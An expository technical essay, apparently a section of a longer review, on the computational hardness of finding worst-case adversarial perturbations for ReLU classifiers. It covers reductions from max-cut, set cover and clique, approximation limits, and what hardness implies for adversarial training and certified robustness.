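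The weights in these constructions are −1, 0, 1/2 and 1, an exact combination that real networks may rarely use. Sälzer and Lange use another construction to show that reachability remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any two positive rational numbers c and d. This version has eight layers, unlimited inputs and separate conditions on many outputs, so it concerns verifying properties and does not directly cover an attacker confined to a box.

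### From verifying properties to attacking classifiers

A special case of a hard problem can be easy. For example, solving linear programs with whole-number variables is NP-hard in general, but those that describe the shortest path through a road network are easy to solve. A proof that verifying arbitrary linear properties is hard therefore leaves open whether attacking a classifier is hard.

Sinha and colleagues made the connection to adversarial training in an appendix of their 2017 paper. By their Lemma 2, for a ReLU network whose loss can be evaluated in polynomial time, there exist weights θ for which maximizing the loss over a box of perturbations is NP-hard. To prove this, they cite Katz and colleagues for the hardness of deciding whether some perturbation raises the loss to at least b, a question that a single call to an exact maximizer would answer. They describe the result as essentially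 due to Katz and colleagues.

The lemma is correct, but its printed proof has two gaps. The proof relies on the earlier construction, including the faulty piece for excluding intermediate inputs. It also does not show how to express the property in *Reluplex* as a loss, which is a single number. That property sets a separate condition on an output for every variable and another on the sum of the clauses, and the proof includes only the claim that a suitable scaling of the weights and the box takes care of this. The maximum-cut network fills both gaps because it allows every input in the box and places one threshold on one output. The one-layer 3-SAT network with the threshold n/2 − 1/2 also fills them.

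*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Given a classifier f, an input x and a radius ε, the problem is to decide whether the box of radius ε around x contains an input that f classifies differently from x. The paper extends the result to targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and to threat sets that measure distance with other norms.

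Their theorem also covers inputs of limited precision, such as digital images and 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the earlier proofs let the attacker choose any real number. Restricting the attacker to a finite grid of pixel values need not make the search easier, as the maximum-cut network shows. Its best inputs are corners of the box, and for an image with 256 brightness levels and a radius of 8 levels, each corner moves every pixel by exactly 8 levels up or down. If the clean pixels are far enough from black and white, all the corners are valid images, so the restriction leaves the maximum unchanged. Limited precision does simplify the proof of membership in NP, because a perturbed image has a fixed length and the certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed therefore works without further argument.

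Marro and Lombardi also show an upper bound: attacking any classifier is in NP if the classifier runs in polynomial time and its inputs have limited precision. Attacking a more complicated architecture that meets these conditions is therefore never harder, in this sense, than attacking a ReLU network. They place a different problem, choosing weights that make a network robust, in a class that most complexity theorists believe is harder.

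Marro and Lombardi note that proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. If every robust network had a short proof of robustness, every graph with no cut of size k would have a short proof that it has none, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists consider that unlikely. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness, so no search could find one.

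### Which networks the theorem covers

By the maximum-cut theorem, for every graph and every k there exist a ReLU network, a clean input and a radius such that finding the worst-case perturbation reveals whether the graph has a cut of size k. In all of the proofs, the weights are computed from the graph or the formula by a fixed procedure, without training. Marro and Lombardi say that they choose their networks without considering how likely such networks are in natural settings. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data and the learning algorithm, and they describe such proofs as very difficult to obtain outside special cases.

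The worst-case perturbation is easy to find for some weights. This is true of networks with one hidden layer and only negative output weights, whose margin is concave. It is also true of many maximum-cut networks, although that family is hard in general. If the vertices of a graph fall into two groups with no edge inside either group, the largest cut contains every edge, and a simple procedure finds it by giving neighbouring vertices opposite values. The four-input cycle is such a graph, so the worst-case perturbation is easy to find for the network on which PGD failed from two thirds of its starting points.

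The "there exists θ" in Lemma 2 has to refer to a sequence of networks of growing size rather than to one fixed network. Sälzer and Lange observe that their problem can be solved in polynomial time once the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, since the algorithm can go through every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs.

The weights do not have to change from graph to graph, however. Suppose the network has one input per vertex, each with the clean value 1/2, and one additional input per pair of vertices, with the clean value 1 if the graph contains that edge and 0 if it does not. Let a be the perturbed value of such an additional input. If ε is at most 1/4, the network can undo the perturbation by computing

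$$b = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 2a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

which is exactly 1 for an edge and exactly 0 for a missing edge. After rescaling the vertex inputs to the unit box, the term max(0, |xᵢ − xⱼ| + b − 1) equals |xᵢ − xⱼ| for an edge and 0 for a missing one. A single network then covers all graphs with n vertices for a given k, and the clean input determines which graph the attacker has to cut. A defender who fixes the weights in advance and varies only the input can therefore still face hard instances, if the weights are of this kind.

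As Sälzer and Lange argue, practical networks easily meet the conditions their proofs require, such as one hidden layer and weights of both signs. But those conditions describe classes of networks that contain hard instances. A trained network can meet every condition and still have a worst-case perturbation that is easy to find, just as a 3-SAT formula with two clauses is easy to solve by hand.

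## Do approximate answers, small networks or smooth losses make the problem easy?

The hardness theorem applies to algorithms that return the exact maximum for every ReLU network of every size. Many NP-hard problems become manageable when a slightly worse answer is acceptable, some part of the instance is small, or the objective is smooth. Each of these helps with the inner maximization in some cases, but none gives a guarantee in the usual setting, where the threat set is a box of fixed radius around an image and the classifier is a ReLU network with thousands of hidden units.

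### Approximating the highest margin

Maximum cut has good approximation algorithms. Tossing a coin for each vertex to choose its side cuts half of the edges on average, and Goemans and Williamson's 1995 algorithm achieves at least 87.8% of the largest cut on average. Since the maximum-cut network's value g at each corner of the box is the size of a cut, the same algorithm finds a corner where g is on average at least 0.878 times its maximum. Håstad later proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the largest cut, about 94.1%, is NP-hard.

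These percentages are compatible with an earlier theorem, cited by Froese and colleagues, that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network over a polyhedron is NP-hard for every multiplicative factor. This is because a classifier's margin is g minus a threshold, and subtracting the threshold does not preserve the approximation ratio.

Suppose the largest cut of a graph is 400 and the classifier errs when g exceeds 399. An attack that reaches a cut of 398 achieves 99.5% of the maximum, but its margin is −1, while the highest possible margin is +1. The attack finds no adversarial example, although one exists.

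The same effect rules out guaranteeing any fixed percentage of the highest margin. Suppose an algorithm always returns a perturbation with at least 1% of the highest margin whenever that margin is positive. In the maximum-cut classifier, the highest margin is at least 1/2 if the graph has a cut of size k and at most −1/2 if it has none. The algorithm would therefore return a margin of at least 0.005 if the cut exists and a negative margin otherwise. The sign would show whether the cut exists, which is an NP-complete problem, and this would still be true if the guarantee were only 0.001%.

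The training loss is always positive, so it can be approximated to within a ratio, but even a very loose ratio leaves the problem hard. Multiplying the margin by 20 moves the two cases to at least +10 and at most −10. The cross-entropy log(1 + exp(m)) is then above 10 in the first case and below 0.00005 in the second, so an algorithm that came within a factor of 1,000 of the highest loss would tell them apart. Allowing a fixed absolute error, such as 5 in the margin, doesn't make the problem easier either, for the same reason. The permitted error would have to grow with the weights.

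In satisfiability too, an approximate answer can be easy to find when the exact one is hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a network with two hidden layers that counts the satisfied clauses of a 3-SAT formula. Its highest output is m, the number of clauses, if the formula is satisfiable, and at most m − 1 otherwise. If each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, an output of 875 is easy to reach, but deciding whether the maximum is 1,000 or at most 999 is hard.

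### Approximating the smallest perturbation

An evaluator can instead try to approximate the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The approximation ratio then applies directly to the distance, with no threshold involved. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest l1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates) within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for a network with n neurons. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

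The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain all n elements. A greedy method, which keeps adding the set with the most uncovered elements, uses at most about ln n times as many sets as necessary. Dinur and Steurer showed in 2014 that no polynomial-time algorithm has a substantially better guarantee unless P equals NP.

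Weng and colleagues turn a collection of d sets into a network with one input u_j per set, all zero in the clean input. With δ = 1/d, the network computes for each set

$$t_j = \max(0,\; u_j - 1 + \delta) - \max(0,\; \delta - u_j)$$

which is positive only if u_j exceeds 1 − δ. For each element, the network takes the largest t_j among the sets that contain this element. The output is the smallest of these values over all elements. It is therefore positive exactly when the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − 1/d cover everything.

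Raising one input that far adds just over 1 − 1/d to the l1 distance. The smallest adversarial distance is therefore (1 − 1/d) times the number of sets in the smallest cover, plus an arbitrarily small excess. For example, with six elements and the five sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, the two larger sets form the smallest cover. Raising their inputs just above 0.8 gives an adversarial example at a distance of slightly more than 1.6. Raising the inputs of the three pairs also works, but at a distance of slightly more than 2.4. An algorithm that approximates the smallest distance therefore approximates the size of the smallest cover by nearly the same factor.

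The theorem applies to verifiers as well as attacks. If a verifier always certified a radius r of at least 1/α of the true distance, then αr would be an upper bound on that distance and at most α times as large. Weng and colleagues conclude that lower and upper bounds of this quality are equally hard to compute. They also show that, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, even 2^(o(nᶜ)) time is not enough, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

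The theorem uses n for the number of neurons, but in the set-cover result n is the number of elements. The proof counts each maximum over several sets as one node, although building it from ReLUs takes several units, so the network can have on the order of nd units. If d is at most a fixed power of n, the logarithm grows only by a constant factor. The smallest distance is then still hard to approximate within some constant times the logarithm of the network's size, but the constant need not be 1.

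This reduction does not carry over to boxes, because raising every input to 1 is a box perturbation of radius 1 and needs no search. A change to the maximum-cut classifier, which is the author's own construction, covers boxes and gives a stronger bound:

1. Replace each vertex input x by max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). This keeps the value between 0 and 1, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving the unit box.
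2. Add an input z with the clean value 0, and add max(0, z − R) to the margin, where R is a large number.

If the graph has a cut of size k, a box of radius 1/2 contains an adversarial example. If it has no such cut, the part of the margin that comes from the cut stays at or below −1/2, and the attacker must raise z above R. The smallest radius is therefore either at most 1/2 or greater than R, and an algorithm that approximated it within a factor of 2R would determine whether the cut exists. R can be a million, or 2ⁿ for a graph with n vertices, since 2ⁿ takes only n + 1 binary digits to write down. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee perturbations at most 10% larger than necessary on all networks.

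### Bounding the slope instead

A certificate can bound the margin without finding the worst perturbation. If the margin rises by at most K per unit of perturbation anywhere in the box, it cannot exceed its clean value plus εK. The smallest valid K is the margin's local Lipschitz constant. For perturbations measured by their largest coordinate, this constant is the largest l1 norm of the gradient in the box.

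Computing this constant is also hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) reduce the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph to this one. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables, and show that no polynomial-time algorithm then approximates the constant within a factor of s^(1−c), for any c > 0, where s is the length of the network's description. The unavoidable error factor can thus grow almost in proportion to s.

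The maximum-cut network shows the connection to the inner maximization directly. At the centre of the unit box g is 0, and every corner is at distance 1/2, so the largest cut is at most K/2. For the reverse bound, let v be the gradient in any region where g is linear. Since g is convex and has no constant term when measured from the centre, a step u from the centre raises g to at least v·u. Choosing u = ½·sign(v) makes this at least half the l1 norm of v, and g never exceeds the largest cut inside the box. So K is exactly twice the largest cut, and computing this slope also solves the original problem.

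Jordan and Dimakis also give an exact method for computing the Lipschitz constant, based on mixed-integer programming. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Froese and colleagues found that the problem is easier for networks that are convex in their input. If perturbations are measured in l1 distance, the Lipschitz constant of such a network can be computed in polynomial time. For the constant that applies to perturbations within a box, they give an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. This algorithm applies to the maximum-cut network, which is convex, but that network has one input per vertex, so the factor can become enormous.

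### Few inputs and few layers

With few inputs, the number of linear pieces stays manageable even for many hidden units, and Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists them all. It starts with the whole input space as one region. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a plane. With d inputs and n units in that layer, the planes cut the space into at most about nᵈ regions. The first layer's output is linear within each region, so each unit in the second layer also switches along a plane there and can cut the region further.

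For a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the description. One linear program per region then finds the highest margin within the part of the region that lies in the box. With hidden layers of 100 units the formula gives:

| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
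| 784 | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10³¹³⁶ |

These are upper bounds. 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, which a laptop can search quickly. With 784 inputs, the formula gives far too high a bound, since 100 units have only about 10³⁰ on-or-off patterns, but checking that many is still impractical.

The number of inputs, d, appears in the exponent, but a better algorithm might move it into a separate factor. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the length of the instance, f can be any function, and c does not depend on d. With d = 10 and N = 10,000, 2ᵈ·N² is about 10¹¹, while Nᵈ is 10⁴⁰.

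Froese and colleagues give strong evidence against such an algorithm. They prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems of choosing k items so that a logical circuit accepts the choice. The number in brackets limits how many gates with three or more inputs can lie on any path through the circuit. Each additional network layer raises the level by one because ReLU layers can simulate layers of such gates. The standard W[1] problem is to find a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that all have edges to each other. Complexity theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

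The reduction for one hidden layer has to be economical with inputs. The maximum-cut network needs one input per vertex, which would make d as large as the graph. Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask for a clique with one vertex of each colour. Their network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of an input selects a vertex:

1. Each vertex gets a whole number as its code. The codes form a Sidon set, in which all sums of two elements differ. The set 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 is an example.
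2. For each colour, the network adds a function of that colour's input. It has a narrow spike of height 1 at the code of every vertex of the colour and is zero elsewhere.
3. For each pair of colours, the network adds a function of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at the sum of the codes of each pair of vertices joined by an edge.

Because the codes form a Sidon set, the sum of two codes identifies the pair of vertices. If an edge joins the vertices with codes 1 and 8, there is a spike at 9, and no other pair of codes adds up to 9. The inputs can reach all the spikes at once only when the chosen vertices form a clique. The maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique of k vertices, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. The spikes for edges are twice as wide as those for vertices, so an input slightly off a code cannot reach the spike of the wrong edge. The network has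 three hidden units per vertex and three per edge, but searching for a clique of ten vertices requires only ten inputs, however large the graph is.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no algorithm finds a clique of size k among n vertices in time f(k)·n^(o(k)), where o(k) grows more slowly than k. The reduction transfers this limit to networks, so for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. This rules out an improvement from nᵈ to n^√d, but not one to n^(d/2). Listing all the regions is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

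Depth can make the problem hard even when a network has only one input. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether such a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. The map T(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2) suggests why. It rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it twice gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and applying it 30 times gives about a billion pieces with only 60 hidden units. So an attacker who can only brighten or darken a whole image, and thus controls one number, can still face a hard problem if the network is deep and has certain weights.

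Froese and colleagues state many of their hardness results for inputs from all of space, whereas an adversarial attacker must stay in a box. Their results on the maximum carry over to a box, because the enumeration algorithm works on any polyhedron and the proof that approximation is hard already restricts every input to lie between 0 and M. For the clique network, M is the cube of the number of vertices, and rescaling the first layer's weights shrinks this box to any radius.

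More generally, if a ReLU network has a positive output anywhere, it has one at a point whose coordinates have polynomially many digits. A sufficiently large box contains this point, and rescaling again gives the box radius ε, so the same argument covers deep networks with one input. However, hardness over a box does not imply hardness over all of space. The maximum-cut classifier, for example, is hard only when a box or an extra layer confines its inputs. Over all of space, g grows without limit for every graph that has an edge, so deciding whether the classifier has a positive margin somewhere is trivial.

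### Smooth losses with a penalty on distance

Sinha and colleagues, who connected the NP-hardness result to adversarial training, also proposed a way around it. They replaced the fixed threat set by a price for distance. The attacker looks for the input x′ that maximizes

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x)$$

where c measures how far x′ is from the clean input x, and γ sets the price. A large γ corresponds to small perturbations.

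Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most Λ times the distance between two inputs. The constant Λ limits the curvature of the loss, whereas the Lipschitz constant K limits its slope. (Sinha and colleagues write L for this curvature constant, which here already stands for the loss.) The loss then satisfies, for any two inputs z and z′,

$$L(z') \le L(z) + \nabla L(z)\cdot(z'-z) + \tfrac{\Lambda}{2}\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

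Take c to be half the squared Euclidean distance. It has constant curvature 1, so the penalty contributes its own linear terms and −(γ/2)‖z′ − z‖². Adding the two gives an objective that lies below its tangent at every point by at least

$$\tfrac{\gamma-\Lambda}{2}\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

If γ exceeds Λ, this amount is positive and the objective is strongly concave, so its single maximum is the only point where gradient ascent can stop. With a suitable step size, each step reduces the remaining distance to the maximum by a fixed factor, so a few steps are enough for a good approximation.

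Sinha and colleagues used the full squared distance in their experiments, which has curvature 2, so the condition becomes 2γ > Λ. They trained a network for MNIST with exponential linear units, which resemble ReLUs but have no kink. With γ at 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37, the penalized problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow larger perturbations, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images. They describe computing the second derivatives at each training image as an approximate check of the condition, but this does not prove that the objective is concave all the way to the perturbed image.

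Smoothness alone does not make the problem easy. Replacing each max(0, z) in the maximum-cut network with the softplus function log(1 + exp(βz))/β raises each hidden unit's output by at most ln 2/β. A graph with m edges has 2m hidden units, so for β = 4m the total error is at most 0.35. The highest margin over the box is still at least 0.5 if a cut of size k exists, and at most −0.15 otherwise. The worst-case perturbation in the box is therefore as hard to find as before.

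For this smoothed network, the penalty makes the problem easy only when it is so large that the attacker does best by leaving the input unchanged. On the four-vertex cycle, β is 16 and Λ is 32. The gradient at the clean input is zero, so for γ above 32 the penalized problem is strongly concave and the clean input is its unique maximum. The worst corner has a margin about 3.65 higher than the clean input, but half its squared distance is 1/2. It therefore beats the clean input only if γ is below about 7.3, which is far too low for strong concavity.

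With ReLUs, no penalty γ is large enough to guarantee a concave problem, because the gradient jumps at each kink and no finite Λ bounds its rate of change. For example, |t| − γt²/2 has two peaks, at t = ±1/γ, for every positive γ. Raising γ moves the peaks closer together but never merges them. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for ReLU networks and recommend smooth activations to obtain one.

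The method's computational guarantee also fails for the box, where distance is the largest change to any coordinate. The other coordinates can then change by up to that amount without increasing the penalty, so the penalty has no curvature in those directions and cannot cancel the upward curvature of the loss. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and use the method only as a heuristic for this distance.

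A Euclidean guarantee bounds the loss over a box, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. If a perturbation's squared Euclidean norm is at most ρ, the loss cannot exceed the maximum of the penalized problem plus γρ. To cover a box of radius ε = 0.3 around a 784-pixel image, the Euclidean ball needs a radius of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, close to the average norm of a whole MNIST image, 9.21. With γ = 0.37, γρ is then about 26, while a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

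Sinha and colleagues present the method as a defence against small perturbations. At larger budgets it is a heuristic like the others, and it did worse than ordinary adversarial training in their tests, especially against attacks within a box.

### When no unit switches

The problem is also easy for a ReLU network if no hidden unit switches on or off anywhere in the box. The margin is then linear there, so the formula for a linear classifier gives the highest margin, and one step of the fast gradient sign method reaches it.

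Weng and colleagues sort the units by computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's input. A unit is always on if its lower bound is at least 0 and always off if its upper bound is at most 0. They mark the rest as units that may switch. For a first-layer unit with weights w, the bounds are its clean input plus or minus ε‖w‖₁. In deeper layers, quick methods may give bounds that are too wide, so they can mark a steady unit as one that may switch, but they never mark a unit that can switch as steady.

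If s units can switch between on and off, the attacker needs at most 2ˢ linear programs, one for each pattern of those units. With s = 20 that is about a million, even if the network has 100,000 units. An instance is hard because of the number of units that can switch, and this number grows with ε. Every unit in the maximum-cut network is at its kink at the clean input, so all of them can switch in any box, however small.

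Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the radii at which they first switch are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first unit switches at a radius of about 0.001, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. At a radius of 0.1, about 100 units can switch, and 2¹⁰⁰ linear programs are too many to solve. In a wide network, the exact formula therefore covers only tiny boxes, unless the units are unusually far from their kinks.

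Whether the linear case is easy also depends on what the attacker may change. Wurm notes that every verification problem studied before his paper can be solved in polynomial time for networks whose units all compute the identity function. But if the attacker may change the weights within small limits instead of only the input, verification becomes at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is this hard even without ReLUs because weights in successive layers multiply each other.

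For units that can switch, Weng and colleagues bound the ReLU between two parallel lines. If a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies between uz/(u − l) and u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the output is between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. Passing these lines through the layers gives a linear function that is never below the margin, and the formula for linear functions then gives an upper bound on the margin without any search. The bound is exact if no unit can switch and can become looser as more units can.

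On small networks where Reluplex could compute the smallest box perturbation exactly, this method ran more than 10,000 times faster but certified a radius two to three times smaller than the exact one. Assuming P ≠ NP, the hardness theorems rule out a polynomial-time method that stays within such a factor on every ReLU network, but not one that does so only on some networks.

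## What does hardness imply for the claim that a training attack is effectively optimal?

Mądry and colleagues concluded from their experiments that PGD can successfully solve the inner maximization, even though the loss is not concave. An attack is effectively optimal if its value stays within a stated gap of the exact maximum on a stated class of networks and inputs. When nobody states the gap and the class, the claim can mean at least four things:

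1. The attack finds the exact maximum for every network.
2. It comes close to the exact maximum on the networks that training produces.
3. No other polynomial-time attack does better.
4. No efficient attacker will find an adversarial perturbation that the training attack missed.

NP-hardness directly refutes only the claim that the attack finds an exact worst-case perturbation on every network. The other three claims depend on which networks training produces and which attackers exist, and NP-hardness doesn't determine either.

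### The exact maximum for every network

The network with 100 copies of the four-input cycle is a counterexample to this claim for PGD, whether or not P equals NP, because a run reaches the maximum with probability 3⁻¹⁰⁰. The hardness theorem adds that, unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time attack misses the exact maximum on some networks.

Random restarts do not change this. Suppose a randomized attack reached the exact maximum with probability at least p on every network. The chance that N independent runs all miss it is at most

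$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}$$

If p were 1/n² for a network with n inputs, 20n² runs would reduce this chance to about 2 in a billion. On the maximum-cut network, these runs would decide almost without error whether the graph has a cut of size k. A successful run produces the cut, and if every run fails, such a cut very probably doesn't exist.

The class BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The attack would therefore put all of NP inside BPP. Most complexity theorists believe BPP equals P, so they consider NP being inside BPP about as unlikely as P = NP. If NP does not lie in BPP, then for every randomized polynomial-time attack and every polynomial, there are networks on which a run succeeds with probability less than one over that polynomial.

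### Close to the maximum on trained networks

The theorem concerns the class of all ReLU networks, and a subset of a hard class can be easy or as hard as the whole class. Nobody has characterized the subset that training produces, so worst-case hardness neither supports nor refutes the claim that PGD finds near-optimal perturbations for trained networks.

A precise version of the claim needs a probability distribution over pairs of a network and an input. The training data, architecture, learning algorithm and random seed produce a random network, and the test data supply a random input. The claim could then be that PGD comes within 0.1 of the highest margin with a probability of at least 99%. To contradict this, a theorem would have to show that PGD, or every fast attack, fails on more than 1% of these pairs, and the known reductions involve no such distribution.

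Marro and Lombardi expect worst-case results to matter in practice. They argue that networks can learn functions as complex as Boolean formulas, and that proving robustness requires showing that no perturbation succeeds, which is harder than showing that one does. They compare this with quantified Boolean formulas, which alternate "there is" and "for all" and are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. But a network that can learn a hard function will not necessarily learn one from training on images. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt their conclusion, because solvers routinely handle very large satisfiability formulas from industry even though satisfiability is itself NP-complete.

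For one fixed network, the theorem gives no lower bound on the running time. On the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only about 230, while a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps needs about 10⁵⁸. The Exponential Time Hypothesis does not give a bound either, because it does not specify the constant in the exponent.

### Better than every other fast attack

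Fast methods for the same NP-hard problem can differ greatly in quality. For maximum cut, the Goemans-Williamson algorithm guarantees a much larger share of the optimum than assigning each vertex to a side at random. A proof that no fast method can always reach 100% of the optimum does not show that a method reaching 67% is the best available.

If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time attack can be beaten by another that is almost as fast, so the claim is false if taken literally. Any such attack A misses the maximum on some network, where a perturbation δ has a higher loss. Let attack B run A, also try δ if it is allowed, and keep the better of the two. B takes only slightly longer than A, never does worse, and does better on that network. This construction is contrived because B just stores one perturbation, so a sensible version of the claim has to specify which networks it covers and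 how large an improvement counts.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search that is competitive in a weaker sense. Applied to attacks, it runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and tests every perturbation they produce. If some program of ℓ bits finds an adversarial perturbation in time t, this search takes roughly 2^ℓ times as long, a factor that does not depend on the network. But for a program of only 100 bytes, the factor is 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹.

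Mądry and colleagues limited their claim to first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack finds significantly better local maxima than PGD. They based this on experiments in which PGD's restarts reached similar loss values and networks trained against PGD also withstood a wide range of other attacks. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist, but suggested that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

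The conjecture cannot hold for all ReLU networks. On the 100 copies, iterated local search should reach the maximum using only loss values and gradients, while independent restarts of PGD fall far short of it. The conjecture must therefore be limited to trained networks, and the hardness theorem is not evidence for or against it there.

The claim also has to be about a style of attack, because restricting an attacker to gradients limits its information less than it seems to. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the margin changes only where a hidden unit switches, and the size and direction of the change determine that unit's weights up to a scale factor. An attacker who compares gradients on both sides of enough of these boundaries can in principle reconstruct the network and then run any algorithm on it, including a complete verifier. Mądry and colleagues defended their class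 of attacks on practical grounds, because nearly all optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods.

### Out of reach of every efficient attacker

Mądry and colleagues compared their first-order attacker to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography, which is limited to polynomial-time computation. They chose a first-order attacker because the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems is still poorly understood.

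In cryptography, a security proof shows that anyone who breaks a scheme efficiently could solve a problem that experts believe is hard. No such proof exists for networks trained with PGD, and NP-hardness is not enough to give one. NP-hardness implies only that each efficient algorithm fails on some instances, which may be rare and may differ between algorithms. Cryptographers need a procedure that generates instances on which every efficient algorithm almost always fails.

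A problem that is hard in general can have easy instances, as Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 encryption scheme shows. They based it on subset sum, the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme a few years later, because the lists that served as keys had a hidden structure that made these instances easy to solve.

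Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that protection from efficient attackers requires hardness on average. Suppose adversarial perturbations exist for at least 30% of test inputs, but every efficient attacker succeeds on at most 10%. Their proof turns this gap into hard formulas:

1. Draw training data, train the classifier, and draw a test input.
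2. Write the statement "some allowed perturbation of this input makes the classifier err" as a Boolean formula. A standard translation does this for any condition that a computer can check quickly. At least 30% of these formulas are satisfiable, but an efficient algorithm can find a satisfying assignment for at most 10%.
3. Bundle many independent formulas into one, which is satisfied when at least 20% of its parts are. With 2,500 parts, this is possible except with a probability below 1 in 10 billion. An efficient algorithm satisfies at most 10% of the parts on average, so it reaches 20% in at most half of the cases.
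4. Require solutions to many independent bundles at once, which makes an efficient algorithm's chance negligible.

The result is a fast procedure for generating formulas that are almost always satisfiable but that no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof assumes that the data can be sampled efficiently, and it works for any gap that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial.

As far as anyone knows, the existence of such a procedure is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Even if P ≠ NP, efficient algorithms might still solve almost every instance that a fast procedure can generate. Efficient attackers would then find nearly all the vulnerable inputs that the training attack missed. So a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that a network is safe from efficient attackers, unless the training attack already misses almost nothing.

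### Proofs of weakness and proofs of robustness

Anyone can verify an adversarial perturbation, however it was found, by checking that it stays within the box and running the network once. Robustness is a claim about every point in the box. Deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete, so unless NP equals coNP, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness that can be checked quickly. A long record of failed attacks does not prove robustness, because a violation may lie at a point that none of them tried.

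Other robust networks do have short proofs, such as the argument that no cut contains all five edges of the five-vertex ring. For ordinary networks, a relaxation can supply the proof. The triangle relaxation of Wong and Kolter is a linear program, so it has a dual, a second program whose solution is a list of multipliers that confirms the upper bound. If that bound is negative, the list is a short proof of robustness.

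The defender also chooses the network, and certified training steers towards networks whose robustness the relaxation can prove. The asymmetry between NP and coNP then restricts this choice, because a defender who requires a short proof cannot use some networks that are in fact robust.

Claims about all efficient attackers are even harder to confirm, because no experiment can run every algorithm, but an experiment can refute them. Garg and colleagues define security as a game in which a challenger trains a classifier, draws a test input and gives it to the attacker. The attacker wins by returning an allowed perturbation that causes an error. The challenger runs in polynomial time if training and data sampling do, so an attacker with a working method can demonstrate it publicly. Mądry and colleagues set up a similar test when they published their networks and invited others to attack them.

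Cryptographers rely on the same kind of evidence when they trust that problems such as factoring are hard, since decades of attempts to solve them efficiently have failed. The attempts on factoring all addressed the same problem, whereas every new dataset, architecture or training method produces a new distribution of networks. Failed attacks on earlier networks are evidence about new ones only if the distributions are similar.

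### Can hardness protect a defender?

A defender might accept that adversarial perturbations exist, provided that no efficient attacker can find them. Garg and colleagues built learning problems where this is provably so, using digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with a public key. Their construction starts from any learning problem with a vulnerable classifier:

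1. Each example consists of the original input, a signature for it, and the matching public key, stored in an error-correcting code. Every example has a new pair of keys.
2. The new classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier passes the original input to the old classifier. Otherwise it reports tampering and gives no label.
3. An attacker who changes the original input has to forge a signature for the changed one, which is infeasible in polynomial time. Swapping the public key for one's own would require changing a fixed fraction of the bits in the code, more than the rules allow.

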